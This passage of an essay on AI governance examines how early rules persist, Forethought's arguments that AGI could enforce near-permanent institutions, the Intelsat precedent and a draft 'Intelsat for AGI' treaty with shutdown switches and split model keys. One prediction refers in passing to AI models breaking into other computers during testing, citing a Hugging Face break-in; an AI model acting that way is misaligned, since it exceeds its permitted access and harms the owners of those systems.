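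Suppose the winner would keep 80 per cent of the gains and give the loser 20. A country with an even chance of winning gets half the gains on average with or without the deal, but the deal removes the risk of getting nothing. A country that puts its chances at 70 per cent expects 62 per cent of the gains with the deal and 70 per cent without it. It may still sign if each additional share of the gains is worth less to it than the one before. If the value of a share rises with its square root, the country will sign as long as it puts its chances below about 81 per cent. The opportunity for a deal therefore shrinks gradually as one side pulls ahead, and it ends early if the leading country is overconfident.

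*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) makes the strongest claim about persistence. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. Institutions today drift from their purpose partly because their staff have their own aims and eventually die. AI staff could keep exact copies of the original instructions, using digital error correction to prevent the copies from degrading. If an AI's aims changed as it learned, the institution could restart an unaltered version of that AI and ask it to decide. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could also stop rivals from overthrowing it.

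Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares an AGI-enforced constitution to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American one means. Such enforcement would rule out the kind of reinterpretation that changed Canada's constitution and the equal-pay article. Founders like Macdonald might then keep the interpretation they wanted. But if they had forecast badly, as all Canada's founders did about social policy, their mistake would be permanent too. Another difficulty with the comparison is that Madison and Hamilton disagreed within a few years about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank.

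Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, provided people first learn to make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it. They acknowledge that perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution they could never change. Pierson's work suggests that founders might still create one, because they often make rules durable to gain an immediate advantage, as did the king who needed a loan. Two rival governments, for example, might accept a treaty permanently enforced by AI just to end a brief crisis.

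Most early rules could disappear within a few years while a handful last indefinitely. In the Pólya urn, the earliest draws matter most. But if rules change easily until some technology makes them hard to change, the rules in force just before that point will matter most, and a rule from 2026 will matter only if it survives until then or shapes its successors. The 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order has already influenced several later laws, so a rule can have this influence even after it is gone.

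### Founding agreements that are meant to be temporary

Founders who can't forecast well could agree on terms for a few years and promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a case where this worked. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite network. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up under an interim agreement in August 1964. Two years earlier, Congress had created COMSAT, a private company, to arrange such a system with other nations.

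Each member's votes depended on its international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5, partly because the count included its long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

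In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to wait. The Americans cared more about the first few years, when Intelsat would choose its technology. They wanted the network to reach poorer countries and win friends there during the Cold War, so they favored geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. The telephone company AT&T would probably have built a different system that served mainly rich countries.

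Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. Talks on its permanent terms began that year, and the resulting agreement took effect four years later. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the network away from COMSAT. Both sides had forecast the balance of power correctly, and each got roughly what it had bargained for. This is good evidence for the rational-design theory, but it is only one case, and Forethought put it forward because it succeeded. By contrast, the GATT's "provisional" terms lasted 47 years.

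However, only the distribution of power was temporary. By 1973 the satellites were in orbit and members had built ground stations to work with them, so the decision the Americans cared about most outlasted the interim agreement. For AI, the decisions made under an interim agreement might include how to build AGI and whose instructions it should follow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, contains a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and stop training the most powerful models on their own. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. All countries that cooperate would share another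 10 per cent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23.

The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first terms should be temporary because the first AGI project might grow into a world government, and nobody should settle a world government's constitution in a hurry. But a project that powerful could also ignore a promise to renegotiate.

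If AGI brings a century of progress in a decade, as Forethought suggests it could, the five-year interim terms could last through fifty years' worth of change. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, so whoever chose its members could influence when the five years began.

The voting rules make it fairly clear who would hold power at the renegotiation. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, which the other members could never reach without the United States. The other members may be less protected against the United States than they appear. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, or nobody had bought any of it yet, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent. That would be enough to amend the treaty alone, unless the treaty counts votes as a fraction of all shares. According to Forethought's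 summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree to major decisions, but the voting clause in the draft treaty leaves this out. The clause would be easy to fix, but real treaties have contained similar gaps that nobody noticed in time.

Forethought also suggests physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding member would have a switch to shut down the data centres. Each would also hold an encrypted part of the models, so using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures might stop the United States from seizing the project, but a switch can't make it accept a smaller share of the votes. The safeguards would also no longer constrain the United States once it could build an equally good system elsewhere.

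Forethought acknowledges that the United States may refuse a deal like Intelsat's if it expects its lead in AI to grow. It might also sign such a deal, benefit from early control, and then concede nothing in later talks. Its allies have more to bargain with than the Europeans did in 1964, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. But that advantage could fade once the United States had enough chips.

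The renewals of the Price-Anderson Act suggest that an end date alone may achieve little. A temporary agreement would be more convincing if its strongest member lost something when talks failed. For example, the American share of votes could fall automatically from 52 to 40 per cent on a fixed date unless the members agreed otherwise. The United States might refuse to sign such a treaty, but its partners would then know before the founding how far they could trust the promise to renegotiate.

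### Predictions that people can check

The following predictions are inferences from Pierson's argument and from AI's short record up to early December 2026, and their probabilities are rough estimates. If a legislature promptly revised an outdated threshold, or a company gave up revenue because of an evaluator's finding, that would suggest founders learn faster than Pierson expects.

- California's law will still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on 31 December 2027, whatever its technology department recommends (about 80 per cent).
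- By the same date, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will have loosened a written safety commitment and given competition as one of its reasons (about 75 per cent).
- Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will have announced by then that an embedded evaluator's finding led it to delay a release by a month or more (about 65 per cent).
- If Congress passes a law on the most powerful models before the end of 2028, the law will include a duty aimed at models that break into other computers during testing, because the Hugging Face break-in was the most striking recent failure (about 70 per cent).
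- If the United States and at least three allies found a joint body to build or license advanced AI before the end of 2030, its founding agreement will set a date for review, and the United States will be able to block any change to the terms (about 85 per cent).
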